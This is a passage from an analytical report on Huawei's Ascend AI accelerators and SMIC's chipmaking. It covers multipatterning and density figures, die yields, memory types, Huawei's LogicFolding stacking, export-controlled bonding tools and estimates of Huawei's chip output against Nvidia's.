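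Ahmad and Wagner worked out how SMIC gets there. It prints lines 128 nm apart and coats their sides with a thin film. It then removes the original lines and leaves the film standing, so that each line has become two. Doing this a second time doubles the number again:

128 ÷ 2 ÷ 2 = 32 nm.

The result is a uniform grid, which SMIC has to cut into a working circuit through further exposures with other masks. Each new pattern has to line up almost perfectly with those already on the wafer. SMIC appears to double the pattern twice for the lowest layer of wiring too, at 32.5 nm, and once for the next two layers, at 38 and 40 nm. TSMC's comparable N6 process leaves about 40 nm between its finest wires and needs at most one doubling.

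Because of these extra steps, the same equipment turns out fewer wafers, and more of the dies have defects. Ahmad and Wagner saw some of the difficulty in the cross-sections, where the trenches for the lowest wires narrow toward the bottom more than those for the more widely spaced wires above.

SMIC has nevertheless reached a respectable density. Analysts calculate density from the gate pitch, which sets the width of a standard circuit cell, and from the cell's height. For cells of similar layout, density is inversely proportional to the product of the two. Compared with TSMC's N6, N+3 comes out at

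107.7 × (57 × 240) ÷ (57 × 228) ≈ 113.4 million transistors per mm².

| Process | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | 63 | 252 | About 93 |
| TSMC N6 | 57 | 240 | 108 |
| SMIC N+3 | 57 | 228 | 113 |
| SMIC N+4 (projected) | 54 | 198 | 138 |
| SMIC N+5 (projected) | 53 | 170 | 164 |
| TSMC N3P | No figure | No figure | 224 |

The N+2 density comes from applying the same formula to its measured dimensions. The N+4 and N+5 rows are Ahmad and Wagner's estimates of what SMIC could do without EUV. TSMC will make Nvidia's Rubin on N3P, which fits twice as many transistors per square millimeter as N+3. Epoch AI expects TSMC's best process to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030.

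TechInsights found that SMIC's N+3 process is much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, although Chinese reports often call it a 5 nm process. Ahmad and Wagner project that SMIC won't match TSMC's 5 nm density until N+4. Comparing a single dimension can also mislead. SMIC's 32.5 nm wiring is tighter than the 36 nm wiring in Intel's newest processors, but Intel has moved the power lines to the back of the wafer, so it doesn't need to pack the wiring on the front as tightly.

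Density also doesn't measure power consumption, where SMIC's chips do worse. The fastest core in the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more work on 1 watt. Part of that difference comes from Huawei's core design, and the rest comes from the older manufacturing process.

The slow gain in density limits how much Huawei can improve the Ascend. Under its 2025 plan, the 970 performs four times as many FP8 operations per second as the 950, but Epoch AI expects the move from N+3 to N+4 to increase density by only about 20 percent. If nothing else about the design improved, Huawei would need about 3.3 times as much logic silicon in each package (4 ÷ 1.2), so it would have to use larger dies or more of them.

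### Why Huawei made the dies smaller

Epoch AI's yield example, in which 70 percent of 137 mm² phone dies work, can also be used to estimate what Huawei gained by shrinking the 950's dies. It implies a defect density of

D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 137 ≈ 0.0026 per mm²,

or about one defect for every 384 mm² of silicon.

Each of the 910C's two logic dies measures about 665 mm², and each of the 950's about 400 mm². At this defect density, the yields would be

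665 mm²: e^(−0.0026 × 665) ≈ 18 percent

400 mm²: e^(−0.0026 × 400) ≈ 35 percent.

The smaller die therefore doubles the share of dies on each wafer that work. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for roughly 106 of the larger dies or 177 of the smaller ones, ignoring the waste at the edge. About 19 of the larger dies would work, enough for nine 910Cs, compared with about 62 of the smaller ones, enough for 31 Ascend 950s. A 950 has 37.5 percent less total processing performance than a 910C, but a wafer of 950s would still deliver about twice as much, so the weaker chip can be the better product for a company short of good wafers.

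How strong this argument is depends on the yield of the phone chip, and the 70 percent is Epoch AI's assumption, not a measurement. Other starting points give very different results:

| If this share of 137 mm² dies works | 400 mm² | 665 mm² | 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 13 percent | 3 percent | 2 percent |
| 70 percent | 35 percent | 18 percent | 12 percent |
| 90 percent | 74 percent | 60 percent | 54 percent |

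If yields were 90 percent, Huawei would gain fairly little by shrinking the die, so its decision to shrink it suggests that SMIC's real yields are well below that. Patel and colleagues also called the yields poor in September 2025, and blamed an immature process, export controls and the size of the Ascend dies.

TechInsights went further in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026). It accepted that N+3 works for phones but predicted that low yields on large dies would make it unviable for data center AI chips. Huawei was already mass-producing the 950PR when this appeared in March, and TrendForce cites a Chinese report that SMIC makes it on N+3. If that report is right, the prediction was too strong about what SMIC can physically produce, though it could still be right about profit. A foundry with commercial customers and a choice of products might not accept a yield of 35 percent,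 but Huawei has few alternatives and Beijing wants the chips.

Huawei also sells many imperfect dies in lower-grade versions of the 950, so these yields understate its output. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) reports that only a fraction of the 950's dies and memory stacks meet the full specification. Some have defects, and others run too slowly or use too much power. Nvidia sorts its logic dies into grades, but Huawei grades the memory as well and pairs the weaker memory with the weaker logic.

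### What is known about the inside of the 950

No laboratory appears to have published a physical teardown of a 950. The nearest substitute is a software-only test that Shan and Patel ran on a working 950PR in October 2026. They had each core read data from the same series of memory addresses and timed each read. A core gets data faster from memory attached to its own die, so cores on the same die should show similar patterns of delay. The cores fell into two clear groups, which confirms that the chip has two logic dies, but the timings can't show which foundry made them.

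The 950PR's memory is harder to identify. Huawei calls it HiBL 1.0 and presents it as its own kind of HBM, but according to TrendForce, it hasn't disclosed where or how the memory is made. Epoch AI thinks it probably isn't HBM. Its main physical evidence is an image said to show an opened 950PR. Two logic dies sit in the middle, with what look like input and output dies on either side. The large modules above and below seem too far from the logic dies to be HBM, which needs very short connections. Epoch AI suggests the memory may be similar to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory used in phones and laptops. It also considers a custom design from CXMT possible.

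The specifications also suggest that the 950PR uses LPDDR rather than HBM. It has as much memory as the 910C but half the bandwidth, even though the 910C's HBM2E was already out of date. The timing is consistent with this, because CXMT was making plenty of LPDDR but very little HBM when the 950PR went into production.

Shan and Patel, however, call the 950PR's memory HBM throughout, and their test chip's status display labels its 128 GB of memory as HBM. The label is weak evidence, since Huawei's software could have kept it from earlier chips. But nobody has confirmed that the image in Epoch AI's argument is genuine, and the low bandwidth could also come from a simple or poorly performing form of HBM. Non-HBM memory is still the more likely explanation. A single cross-section of the memory would settle the question, because HBM dies have vertical copper connections running through the silicon,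 which ordinary LPDDR lacks.

The answer matters for the supply of chips. If the 950PR uses ordinary memory, Huawei can build it without touching its scarce HBM.

### SMIC's capacity and Huawei's own factories

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this forecast conservative. It is now more than a year old, and SMIC hasn't published a roadmap for its advanced nodes to check it against.

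If they are roughly right, SMIC no longer holds the Ascend back. A tenth of the 2026 capacity is 6,000 wafers a month. At 31 chips per wafer, from the 35 percent yield above, that gives

6,000 × 12 × 31 ≈ 2.2 million Ascend 950s a year,

before losses at the wafer's edge and in packaging. Epoch AI expects Huawei to build only about half that many 950s in 2026, mainly because it is short of HBM. SMIC does have other customers for its advanced wafers, among them Cambricon, and phone processors earn it more than large AI dies while yields are low.

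Huawei is also building its own factories. According to Patel and colleagues, its spending on chipmaking equipment rose from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. A related company, SiCarrier, copies foreign tools and has raised $2.8 billion. Patel and colleagues cite reports that factories they believe to be Huawei's could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. The spending indicates Huawei's intentions better than its output, because a fully equipped new factory can still be years from a good yield. When Patel and colleagues wrote, SMIC was still making all of Huawei's high-volume chips.

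Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry. Restrictions aimed at SMIC alone would then cover less of China's advanced production. The licenses will also make future teardowns harder to interpret, because chips made with the same process at two foundries would look nearly the same.

### China's attempt to build lithography machines

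More factories need more lithography machines. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reported in July 2026 that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, which SMIC needs for its 7 nm-class nodes. These machines sharpen the image by putting water between the lens and the wafer. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) gives a target of five DUV machines a year, while ASML makes 130.

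Huawei has put itself at the center of China's effort to build its own DUV lithography machines, backing the companies that make the critical parts and connecting them with chipmakers such as SMIC (Li, 2026, *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML*). But the machines are not yet fully Chinese. The leading model uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, which sells them only to ASML, according to a Financial Times report cited in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). The lens is among the hardest parts of a lithography machine to make, and a program that relies on diverted lenses can't easily grow.

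EUV is further off. Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed in October 2026 that China is developing the technology, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). A prototype machine exists, but as of August it had not produced any chips, James reports. That autumn a Chinese start-up demonstrated a 15-watt EUV light source with 90 percent domestic components. The source's power limits how many wafers a machine can expose in an hour, and Tom's Hardware, in *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*, judged this one still years from practical use. Jo (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the whole program in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*.

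Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese chipmaking machines to get SMIC past 5 nm-class density until after 2030, so for the rest of the decade Huawei can fit more transistors into a given area mainly by stacking one die on another. It has already done this in a phone chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, though the lower die holds mostly cache memory and input-output circuits, according to a teardown described in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026).

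## Huawei's plan to stack logic circuits

Huawei calls this way of stacking logic LogicFolding. He Tingbo, the head of its semiconductor business, presented the method on May 25, 2026, at the International Symposium on Circuits and Systems (ISCAS), an engineering conference in Shanghai. In its announcement of the speech, Huawei (2026) set a 2031 target of high-end chips with a transistor density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process, which is far denser than anything SMIC can print in a single layer.

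### Tau scaling

LogicFolding is part of a broader idea that Huawei calls the Tau Scaling Law. Tau (τ) is the symbol engineers use for a circuit's characteristic delay. In *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, He (2026) argues that the real goal of shrinking transistors was always to make computers faster, partly by giving signals less far to travel. A company that can't shrink its transistors can look for other ways to save time in the transistor, the circuit, the whole chip or a system of many chips, and LogicFolding saves time in the circuit.

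Her formula for progress is

τ (next year) = τ (this year) ÷ α,

where α is about 1.3 for phones and up to 10 for AI. This is a goal more than a law, since α differs from product to product. The 10 also can't come from the chips alone, because Huawei plans only to double computing power with each Ascend generation. The rest would have to come from larger systems, faster links and better software.

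In *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, a commentary for TechInsights, Hutcheson (2026) wrote that "there's little new here", which is fair about the general idea. Chip designers have always tried to cut delays, and AMD already sells processors with a layer of cache memory bonded to the processor die. But Huawei's connections between the layers are much denser than AMD's. Qualcomm, the American phone chip designer, will also license the patents behind LogicFolding, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Downing.

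### How folding works

A processor works in steps, one for each tick of its clock. In each step, signals leave one set of storage cells and travel through logic gates to another set. The slowest of these routes, called the critical path, limits how fast the clock can tick.

Much of the delay on a modern chip comes from the wires. A longer wire has more resistance (R) and more capacitance (C), the charge needed to change its voltage. Both grow with its length L, so

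delay ∝ R × C ∝ L².

Halving the length of a plain wire therefore cuts its delay to a quarter. Designers already break up long wires with small amplifiers called buffers, which reduce the delay but take up space and use power. LogicFolding instead puts part of the circuit on a second layer of silicon, so a signal that used to cross hundreds of micrometers drops a few micrometers to the other layer. According to *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026), this shortened the wires on folded paths by 20 percent in typical cores and by up to 70 percent on some critical paths. In one block, the number of buffers in the clock wiring fell from 43,600 to 19,000.

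Hybrid bonding joins the layers without solder. The factory finishes two wafers separately, polishes them very flat, aligns them face to face, presses them together and heats them. The glass-like oxide surfaces bond, and the copper pads on each side expand until they fuse. HBM stacks use tiny solder bumps, but even these are too large and too far apart for splitting a logic circuit across layers.

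In advanced commercial logic chips, hybrid bonds are about 10 micrometers (µm) apart. Huawei has reached 1.5 µm:

10 µm: 1 ÷ 0.010² = 10,000 connections per mm²

1.5 µm: 1 ÷ 0.0015² ≈ 444,000 connections per mm².

The top wires on each die are 0.72 µm apart. If the pads are much farther apart than that, signals have to travel sideways to reach them, which adds back some of the wire that folding was supposed to remove. In her May paper, He Tingbo put the practical limit for pad spacing at about three times the wire spacing. The first folded chip is at 2.1 times, and Huawei plans to reach equal spacing within three years.

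Each vertical connection also adds some resistance and capacitance, so folding only helps where it saves more delay than it adds. Huawei thinks it does so today for critical paths in phone chips and for on-chip memory. For other circuits, whether folding helps depends on the workload.

### Why memory might move onto the die

Folding makes one problem of AI chips worse. HBM sits beside the logic die, so all its data must enter through the edges. If a square die has sides of length N, then

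computing power ∝ N²

memory bandwidth ∝ N.

Doubling a die's width and height quadruples its computing power but only doubles the length of its edge, through which data enters and leaves. Adding a second layer of logic doubles the computing power without adding any edge, so the arithmetic units would spend more time waiting for data.

Huawei plans to bond memory directly to the face of the logic die. The connections then cover an area instead of a line, so bandwidth can grow with N² too. *M3D-FLOW* (2026), an academic design for an AI chip with stacked memory on top of its logic, cites hybrid bonds with up to 110,000 connections per mm² and an internal bandwidth of tens of terabytes per second, compared with 4 TB/s for the Ascend 950DT.

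Huawei plans to stack memory on logic in the 2030s. A memory maker would have to design its dies around Huawei's, and the memory would have to tolerate heat from the adjacent logic. YMTC, a Chinese maker of flash memory, already uses hybrid bonding in its products, so China has some of the necessary experience. Nvidia also has long-term plans to put memory on logic.

### What the first folded chip achieved

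Huawei launched the first mass-produced folded chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, in a tri-fold phone on September 7, 2026, according to Caixin's *Huawei Unveils First Mass-Produced Logic-Folding Chip in New Tri-Fold Phone* (2026). Its gains over the flat Kirin 9030 Pro are usually summarized as 54 percent more density, 41 percent less power and a 13 percent higher clock speed.

The last two figures come from different settings of the same processor core. For the power figure, Huawei ran the core just fast enough to match its predecessor's score on a benchmark, with a 9 percent lower clock speed and 0.2 volts less. The 13 percent is the increase in top speed, from 2.75 to 3.1 GHz. At full speed the core scores 18 percent higher than its predecessor but uses more power per square millimeter. A phone would have to switch between the two settings to get each gain.

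The 41 percent saving comes from Huawei's own benchmark. On Geekbench 6, a widely used public test, the saving was 23 percent (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026, *Huawei's "Chip Queen" Explains Why Her Chip Overtaking Plan Can Succeed Technically*).

The AI part of the chip, or NPU, had the largest saving: 66 percent less power at the same speed. But shorter wires explain only part of it. The power a circuit uses for computing is proportional to

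C × V² × f,

where C is the capacitance that it charges and discharges, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. Huawei lowered the NPU's voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 and its frequency by 63 percent. With the same C, power would have fallen to

(0.55 ÷ 0.85)² × 0.37 ≈ 0.15

of its old level, but it fell only to 0.34. The NPU must therefore be charging more than twice as much capacitance as before. This fits the design, which has four large cores where the old one had one large and two small. Much of the saving came from spreading the work over more hardware and running it slowly at a low voltage. A larger flat chip could do the same, but it would take up more room in the phone.

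Huawei's density figure of 238 million transistors per mm², up from 155 million, counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. If the two dies are the same size, each layer averages 119 million per mm², so each transistor takes about 30 percent more silicon than before.

Independent tests broadly support Huawei's claims. The Chinese reviewer Geekerwan found that the processor used over 30 percent less power than its predecessor at the same clock speed, as reported in 凤凰网's *韬定律表现如何！麒麟9050完整性能测试* (2026). Its Geekbench 7 single-core score was 1,813, up 14 percent, and its multi-core score was 8,159, up 20 percent. Apple's A19 Pro scored 3,421 and 10,099. The phone's software limited the clock speed during the test, and 凤凰网 estimated that the chip's real performance was 10 to 15 percent higher. Even with that adjustment, the Kirin's single-core performance is well below the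 A19 Pro's.

Geekerwan also had a laboratory cut the chip open, and Bùi describes the findings in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*. The upper die appears to use SMIC's N+3 process and the lower one the older N+2. Each major block spans both dies, but in the fastest processor core most of the arithmetic units are on top, with their cache directly underneath. This shortens a path that the core uses constantly to fetch data. It is also a cautious kind of folding, since cache runs cooler than arithmetic units. The chip therefore gives little evidence of how two stacked layers of heavily used logic would behave, an arrangement that an AI chip might need.

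### Why an AI chip is harder to fold

Yield is the most obvious difficulty. Huawei bonds whole wafers because this aligns the pads more precisely than placing dies one at a time. The drawback is that a good die can end up on top of a bad one. Without spare circuits, the share of good stacks is the yield of one die squared. On Epoch AI's assumption that 70 percent of phone dies work:

137 mm² (phone): 0.70² ≈ 49 percent

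400 mm² (the size of a logic die in the Ascend 950): 0.35² ≈ 12 percent

800 mm² (close to the largest possible die): 0.12² ≈ 1.5 percent.

A flat 950 also needs two good dies, but the factory can test them first and throw away only the bad ones. At these yields, two wafers contain about 124 good dies, enough for 62 flat chips. Bonding the same two wafers together would give about 22 good stacks. Huawei would lose almost two thirds of its output before counting any failures in bonding.

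Better manufacturing would reduce the loss. If 90 percent of phone dies worked, about 54 percent of the 400 mm² stacks would work. Huawei can also switch off damaged cores, as it does now. It reports a yield of nearly 100 percent "with smart redundancy", but this figure seems to refer to the vertical connections, not the dies.

Heat is the second difficulty. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while an AI chip draws hundreds. An AI chip that draws 400 watts and has 800 mm² of logic would give off 0.5 watts per mm² if laid flat. Folded into two layers on half the area, it would give off 1 watt per mm², unless folding also cut its power. Heat from one layer would also have to escape through the other.

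He Tingbo argues that folding cuts power, and that designers can avoid hot spots by not placing two busy circuits on top of each other. But while the Kirin's signal processor used 25 percent less power, its area shrank by 40 percent, so it produced about a quarter more heat per square millimeter. Huawei says it has fixed this in test chips for 2027. A harder problem is that the NPU, graphics processor and main processor all exceeded their predecessors' power density at full speed. This matters for AI chips because companies that are short of them have strong reason to run them near full speed.

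The upper die gets its power through copper-filled holes in the lower one, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), and no circuits can sit right next to them. Geekerwan counted about 80,000 TSVs in the Kirin, and the space around them takes up 8 percent of the lower die. An AI chip needs far more current than the Kirin. Large stacks also warp more as they heat and cool, and Huawei needs to align the layers to within half a micrometer.

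Design software is another obstacle. Existing tools mostly treat each die as a separate object, but a folded circuit has to work as a single unit. The two wafers may also come from different batches and have transistors of slightly different speeds, which makes it harder to get signals to arrive on time.

AI chips do have one advantage, because they run huge numbers of similar calculations in parallel and the parallel parts of the Kirin gained the most from folding. Huawei can also practice on phones. It sells tens of millions of them, so the bonding lines will have processed many wafers before the first folded Ascend.

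### The timetable and the 1.4 nm claim

| Year | Huawei's phone chips (million transistors per mm², by Huawei's count) | Ascend | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 155, flat | 910C, flat | Blackwell Ultra, flat |
| 2026 | 238, folded | 950, flat | Rubin, flat |
| 2028 | Folded | 970, flat | Feynman, reportedly stacked |
| 2030 | 292, folded | 990, first folded Ascend | No figure |
| 2031 | 400, folded | No figure | No figure |

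TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* reports that the July version of He's paper still had the Ascend 990 arriving around 2030. If both companies keep to their plans, Nvidia will stack logic in an AI chip two years before Huawei, and with much denser layers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Feynman will have over 500 million transistors per mm² of footprint, compared with 137 million for the unstacked Ascend due the same year. This assumes that both of Feynman's layers use TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process. If one used the older N3P, the total would still be around 470 million.

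Huawei's own density figures are not directly comparable with these, because it uses a more generous formula. It counts two transistors for every gate pitch and cell height. With the dimensions that SemiAnalysis measured for N+3, this gives

2 ÷ (57 nm × 228 nm) ≈ 154 million per mm²,

almost exactly Huawei's 155 million. The more common method gives 113 million for the same process. Dividing Huawei's figures by the ratio of the two, about 1.36, puts its 2031 target at roughly 290 million on the common scale. That is a little more than one layer of TSMC's 1.6 nm-class process, so a claim to match a flat 1.4 nm chip in density is at least plausible. But TSMC plans to have its 1.4 nm process ready by 2029, and it can stack layers too.

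"Equivalent to 1.4 nm" means only that the stacked chip would fit as many transistors over a given area as a real 1.4 nm chip. The transistors would still be 5 to 7 nm class and would use more energy per operation than real 1.4 nm ones. Huawei would also have to pay for at least two processed wafers and for bonding them, and would lose chips to defects in either layer. Epoch AI therefore expects such a chip to be less power-efficient, have a lower yield and cost more than a single-layer 1.4 nm chip.

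Huawei hasn't said how many layers it will need. By Huawei's own count, two layers of N+3 can hold at most about 310 million transistors per mm². Two layers of N+5, the densest process SemiAnalysis thinks SMIC could reach without EUV, would hold about 440 million. To meet its 2031 target, Huawei therefore needs either a third layer or most of the progress SMIC could still make without EUV.

### Which tools China can still buy

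Hybrid bonding suits Huawei partly because American export controls cover little of the equipment. Epoch AI lists the main steps:

| Step | Main foreign suppliers | Controlled? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching holes for TSVs | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's tools are, Tokyo Electron's are not |
| Lining and filling TSVs | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Accretech | Limited restrictions |
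| Temporary bonding and alignment | SUSS MicroTec, EV Group | No |
| Bonding wafer to wafer | EV Group | No |
| Bonding die to wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Inspection | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

The polishing machines that flatten wafers before bonding are also uncontrolled. Epoch AI concludes that China can buy what it needs for two layers, and that the controls start to matter when Huawei tries to raise yields or add a third layer. The table doesn't fully support this. Inspection tools, which are among the most useful for improving yields, are uncontrolled. The two-layer Kirin already contains 80,000 TSVs, so Huawei's suppliers must have working tools for the controlled steps, whether they bought them before the controls, got them from a company the rules don't cover or had them made in China. Huawei would need more of these tools to add layers, but it wouldn't need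 any type of tool that China lacks entirely.

Sales figures suggest that Chinese companies are buying bonders. China's share of sales at the Dutch company Besi, the leading maker of die-to-wafer bonders, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. Huawei relies more on wafer-to-wafer bonders, but their main supplier, the Austrian company EV Group, doesn't publish its accounts. China is also developing substitutes. The equipment maker Naura introduced its own hybrid bonder in March 2026.

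## How many chips Huawei can make

Huawei doesn't plan to fold an Ascend until 2030, so until then its total computing power depends heavily on how many flat chips it can build. Huawei doesn't publish that number, so outsiders estimate it from the supply of parts. Their estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to 800,000 chips.

### Counting chips from their parts

An AI chip needs logic dies and memory, and a factory can finish only as many chips as the scarcer part allows. Some packages then fail during assembly. For chips that use HBM, the calculation is

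finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip).

A 910C takes two dies and eight stacks, and a 950DT takes two dies and four stacks.

The supply of good dies is itself an estimate. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview about Chinese chip output, Chris McGuire names the main unknowns: the yield of the dies, the yield of packaging, and the share of advanced wafers that goes to AI chips instead of phones. These multiply, so modest disagreements about each one produce very different totals. McGuire's generous and pessimistic rates give

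0.30 × 0.75 × 0.50 ≈ 11 percent

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.25 ≈ 1.3 percent.

The same wafers would therefore yield nine times as many chips at the generous rates. McGuire calculated that even at those rates, Huawei would need 11 million wafers to match Nvidia's output in 2027, when SMIC is forecast to have capacity for under one million advanced wafers. McGuire assumed a 26-fold gap between the two companies' chips, which the newer Ascend roadmap has reduced. But even if Huawei needed only a third as many wafers, that would still be almost four times SMIC's forecast capacity.

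### Why the estimates for 2025 differ fourfold

| Source | Chips in 2025 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 or fewer | Ascend production capacity |
| SemiAnalysis, according to McGuire | 200,000–300,000 | Finished chips |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | 300,000–400,000 | Planned production |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | All Ascends, including 653,000 910Cs |
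| Epoch AI | 800,000 | All Ascends |

The lowest figure comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls (The National, 2025). McGuire told ChinaTalk that the government probably had good reason for publishing it, but Patel and colleagues called it "significantly off the mark" in SemiAnalysis.

The figures in the second row seem to be mixed up. McGuire reports that SemiAnalysis expected 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. In the SemiAnalysis report, Patel and colleagues give 805,000 chips for 2025. Their figure of 250,000 to 300,000 is for 2026 and assumes that Huawei has only Chinese HBM. Their 1.5 million for 2025 is the number of chips, not dies, that SMIC could supply dies for, and most of those chips need two dies.

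The gap between roughly 200,000–400,000 and 800,000 comes partly from differences in what people count. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg story in Gulf News, reports a plan to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, about double the 2025 level. This implies about 300,000 910Cs in 2025 but leaves out the 910B. The story also gives a target of up to 1.6 million dies, which is easy to mistake for a number of chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC's 2.9 million dies were enough for 1.85 million chips, made up of 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs.

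Kessler may also have meant only what Chinese factories could produce. In that case the figure would exclude chips with TSMC dies, which could have been enough for all of Huawei's sales that year. The two highest estimates do little to confirm each other, because Epoch AI starts from the same stockpile of 13 million HBM stacks as SemiAnalysis and also uses SemiAnalysis's forecasts of Chinese HBM capacity.

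Revenue provides a rough check. Huawei earned $7.5 billion from AI chips in 2025, according to a Financial Times report that Arámburo summarized for Reuters. Dividing this by the number of chips gives the average price:

200,000 chips: $37,500

350,000 chips: about $21,400

805,000 chips: about $9,300.

If the lowest estimate is right, Huawei charged an average of nearly $40,000, the price Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's far more powerful B300. If the highest is right, its average price was well below the roughly $16,000 cited for the first 950PR card. The revenue best fits a total of perhaps 350,000 to 500,000 Ascends. It could also fit a higher total if Huawei put many of them into its own cloud without booking them as sales.

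Huawei's count of its supernodes points the other way. In the company's text from September 2026, which Caijing published, Huawei reported more than 1,000 deployed supernodes with the 910C, and TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) has the same figure. If each contains the full 384 chips, that makes

1,000 × 384 = 384,000 chips.

If Kessler's figure is right, Huawei would have needed to build another 184,000 910Cs by mid-September 2026 and put every 910C it ever made into a supernode. This is possible but unlikely, since Huawei also sells smaller servers. The higher estimates would give Huawei more than enough 910Cs for the supernodes. Patel and colleagues estimate 653,000 for 2025 and Epoch AI estimates 430,000 for 2026, which adds up to almost 1.1 million.

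The supernode count is a company claim, however, and accounts of it differ. In *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Dong and Bai (2026) attribute the 1,000 systems to the Ascend series as a whole. Some would then be 950 systems, which hold up to 1,024 chips each, so there would be fewer 910Cs.

### The foreign memory stockpile

Huawei could build so many chips in 2025 because China had bought a lot of foreign HBM just before the United States restricted it. BIS announced the controls on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped seven million stacks to China between those dates. They put Samsung's total at 11.4 million and the total from all suppliers at 13 million. Buyers had months of warning because officials and the press had discussed the restrictions beforehand.

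Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei. It then subtracts what Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025 for 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. With a fifth of the chips lost in packaging, production used

(300,000 × 4 + 610,000 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 7.6 million stacks.

The remaining 2.8 million are enough for

2.8 million ÷ 8 × 0.8 = 280,000 more 910Cs.

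This calculation also limits how low Huawei's packaging yield can be. At the 50 percent yield in McGuire's pessimistic case, the same production would have required about 12.2 million stacks, more than Huawei's whole share. Either the yield is higher than that, or Huawei made fewer chips than Epoch estimates.

Smuggling has added to the stockpile. Two distributors of Samsung products, CoAsia and Faraday, allegedly got HBM into China after the cut-off. Patel and colleagues describe a scheme in which the memory arrived attached to chips that didn't work. After they exposed it, the distributors' revenue returned to normal, so they believe this channel closed in 2025, but they allow that others may exist.

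Epoch AI estimates the amount of smuggled HBM by treating the two companies' unusually high revenue as payment for it at $15 per gigabyte. It concludes that using smuggled memory in 2025 left enough of the stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs in 2026, and that newer deliveries could support 80,000 950DTs. Epoch calls these figures highly speculative. The total would be lower if buyers paid more than $15 per gigabyte, and higher if there were other suppliers that haven't been discovered.

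### What Huawei will probably make in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips, nearly twice its figure for 2025. The last column converts each group, counting each 910C as 0.81 H100e and each 950 as 0.51.

| Chip | Number | Source of memory | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Probably ordinary Chinese memory, not HBM | About 380,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign stockpile, stretched by smuggling | About 350,000 |
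| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC | About 120,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | About 40,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | About 890,000 |

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's total at 880,000 H100e. It expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100e, so Huawei's total is 3.8 percent of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch's confidence intervals, the share reaches only 6 percent.

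Half of Epoch's 1.5 million total, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a reported Huawei plan rather than a count of parts. Epoch notes that its total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of 1.5 million expected shipments, but that figure is also Huawei's own expectation, so it is weaker support than an independent estimate would be. According to Arámburo, Huawei expected about $12 billion in AI chip revenue for 2026, based on orders it had by May. Spread over 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 each, half the price cited for a 950PR card. Later orders may have raised the revenue, but the figure gives some reason to think Huawei will sell fewer than 1.5 million chips.

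The computing total is probably a little high as well. Epoch counts every 950PR at full speed, but the first card to use the chip runs at only 78 percent of that. If all 750,000 chips ran that slowly, Huawei's total would fall by about 80,000 H100e.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues had instead expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026, and thought it couldn't reach even a million chips without more foreign HBM. This looks about right for chips that use HBM. Epoch's estimate includes 750,000 of them, slightly fewer than the 805,000 Ascends of 2025. But Patel and colleagues underestimated Huawei's willingness to build a chip without HBM. They had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models, whereas Huawei designed the 950PR to use it for prefill, which needs less bandwidth.

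McGuire assumes growth rates for a median case and an aggressive case instead of counting memory. The H100e figures in parentheses use the same conversion as above.

| Year | Median case | Aggressive case | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 (0.32 million) | 800,000 (0.65 million) | 800,000 |
| 2026 | 1 million (0.66 million) | 2 million (1.31 million) | 1.5 million (0.88 million) |
| 2027 | 2 million (1.01 million) | 4 million (2.02 million) | No figure |

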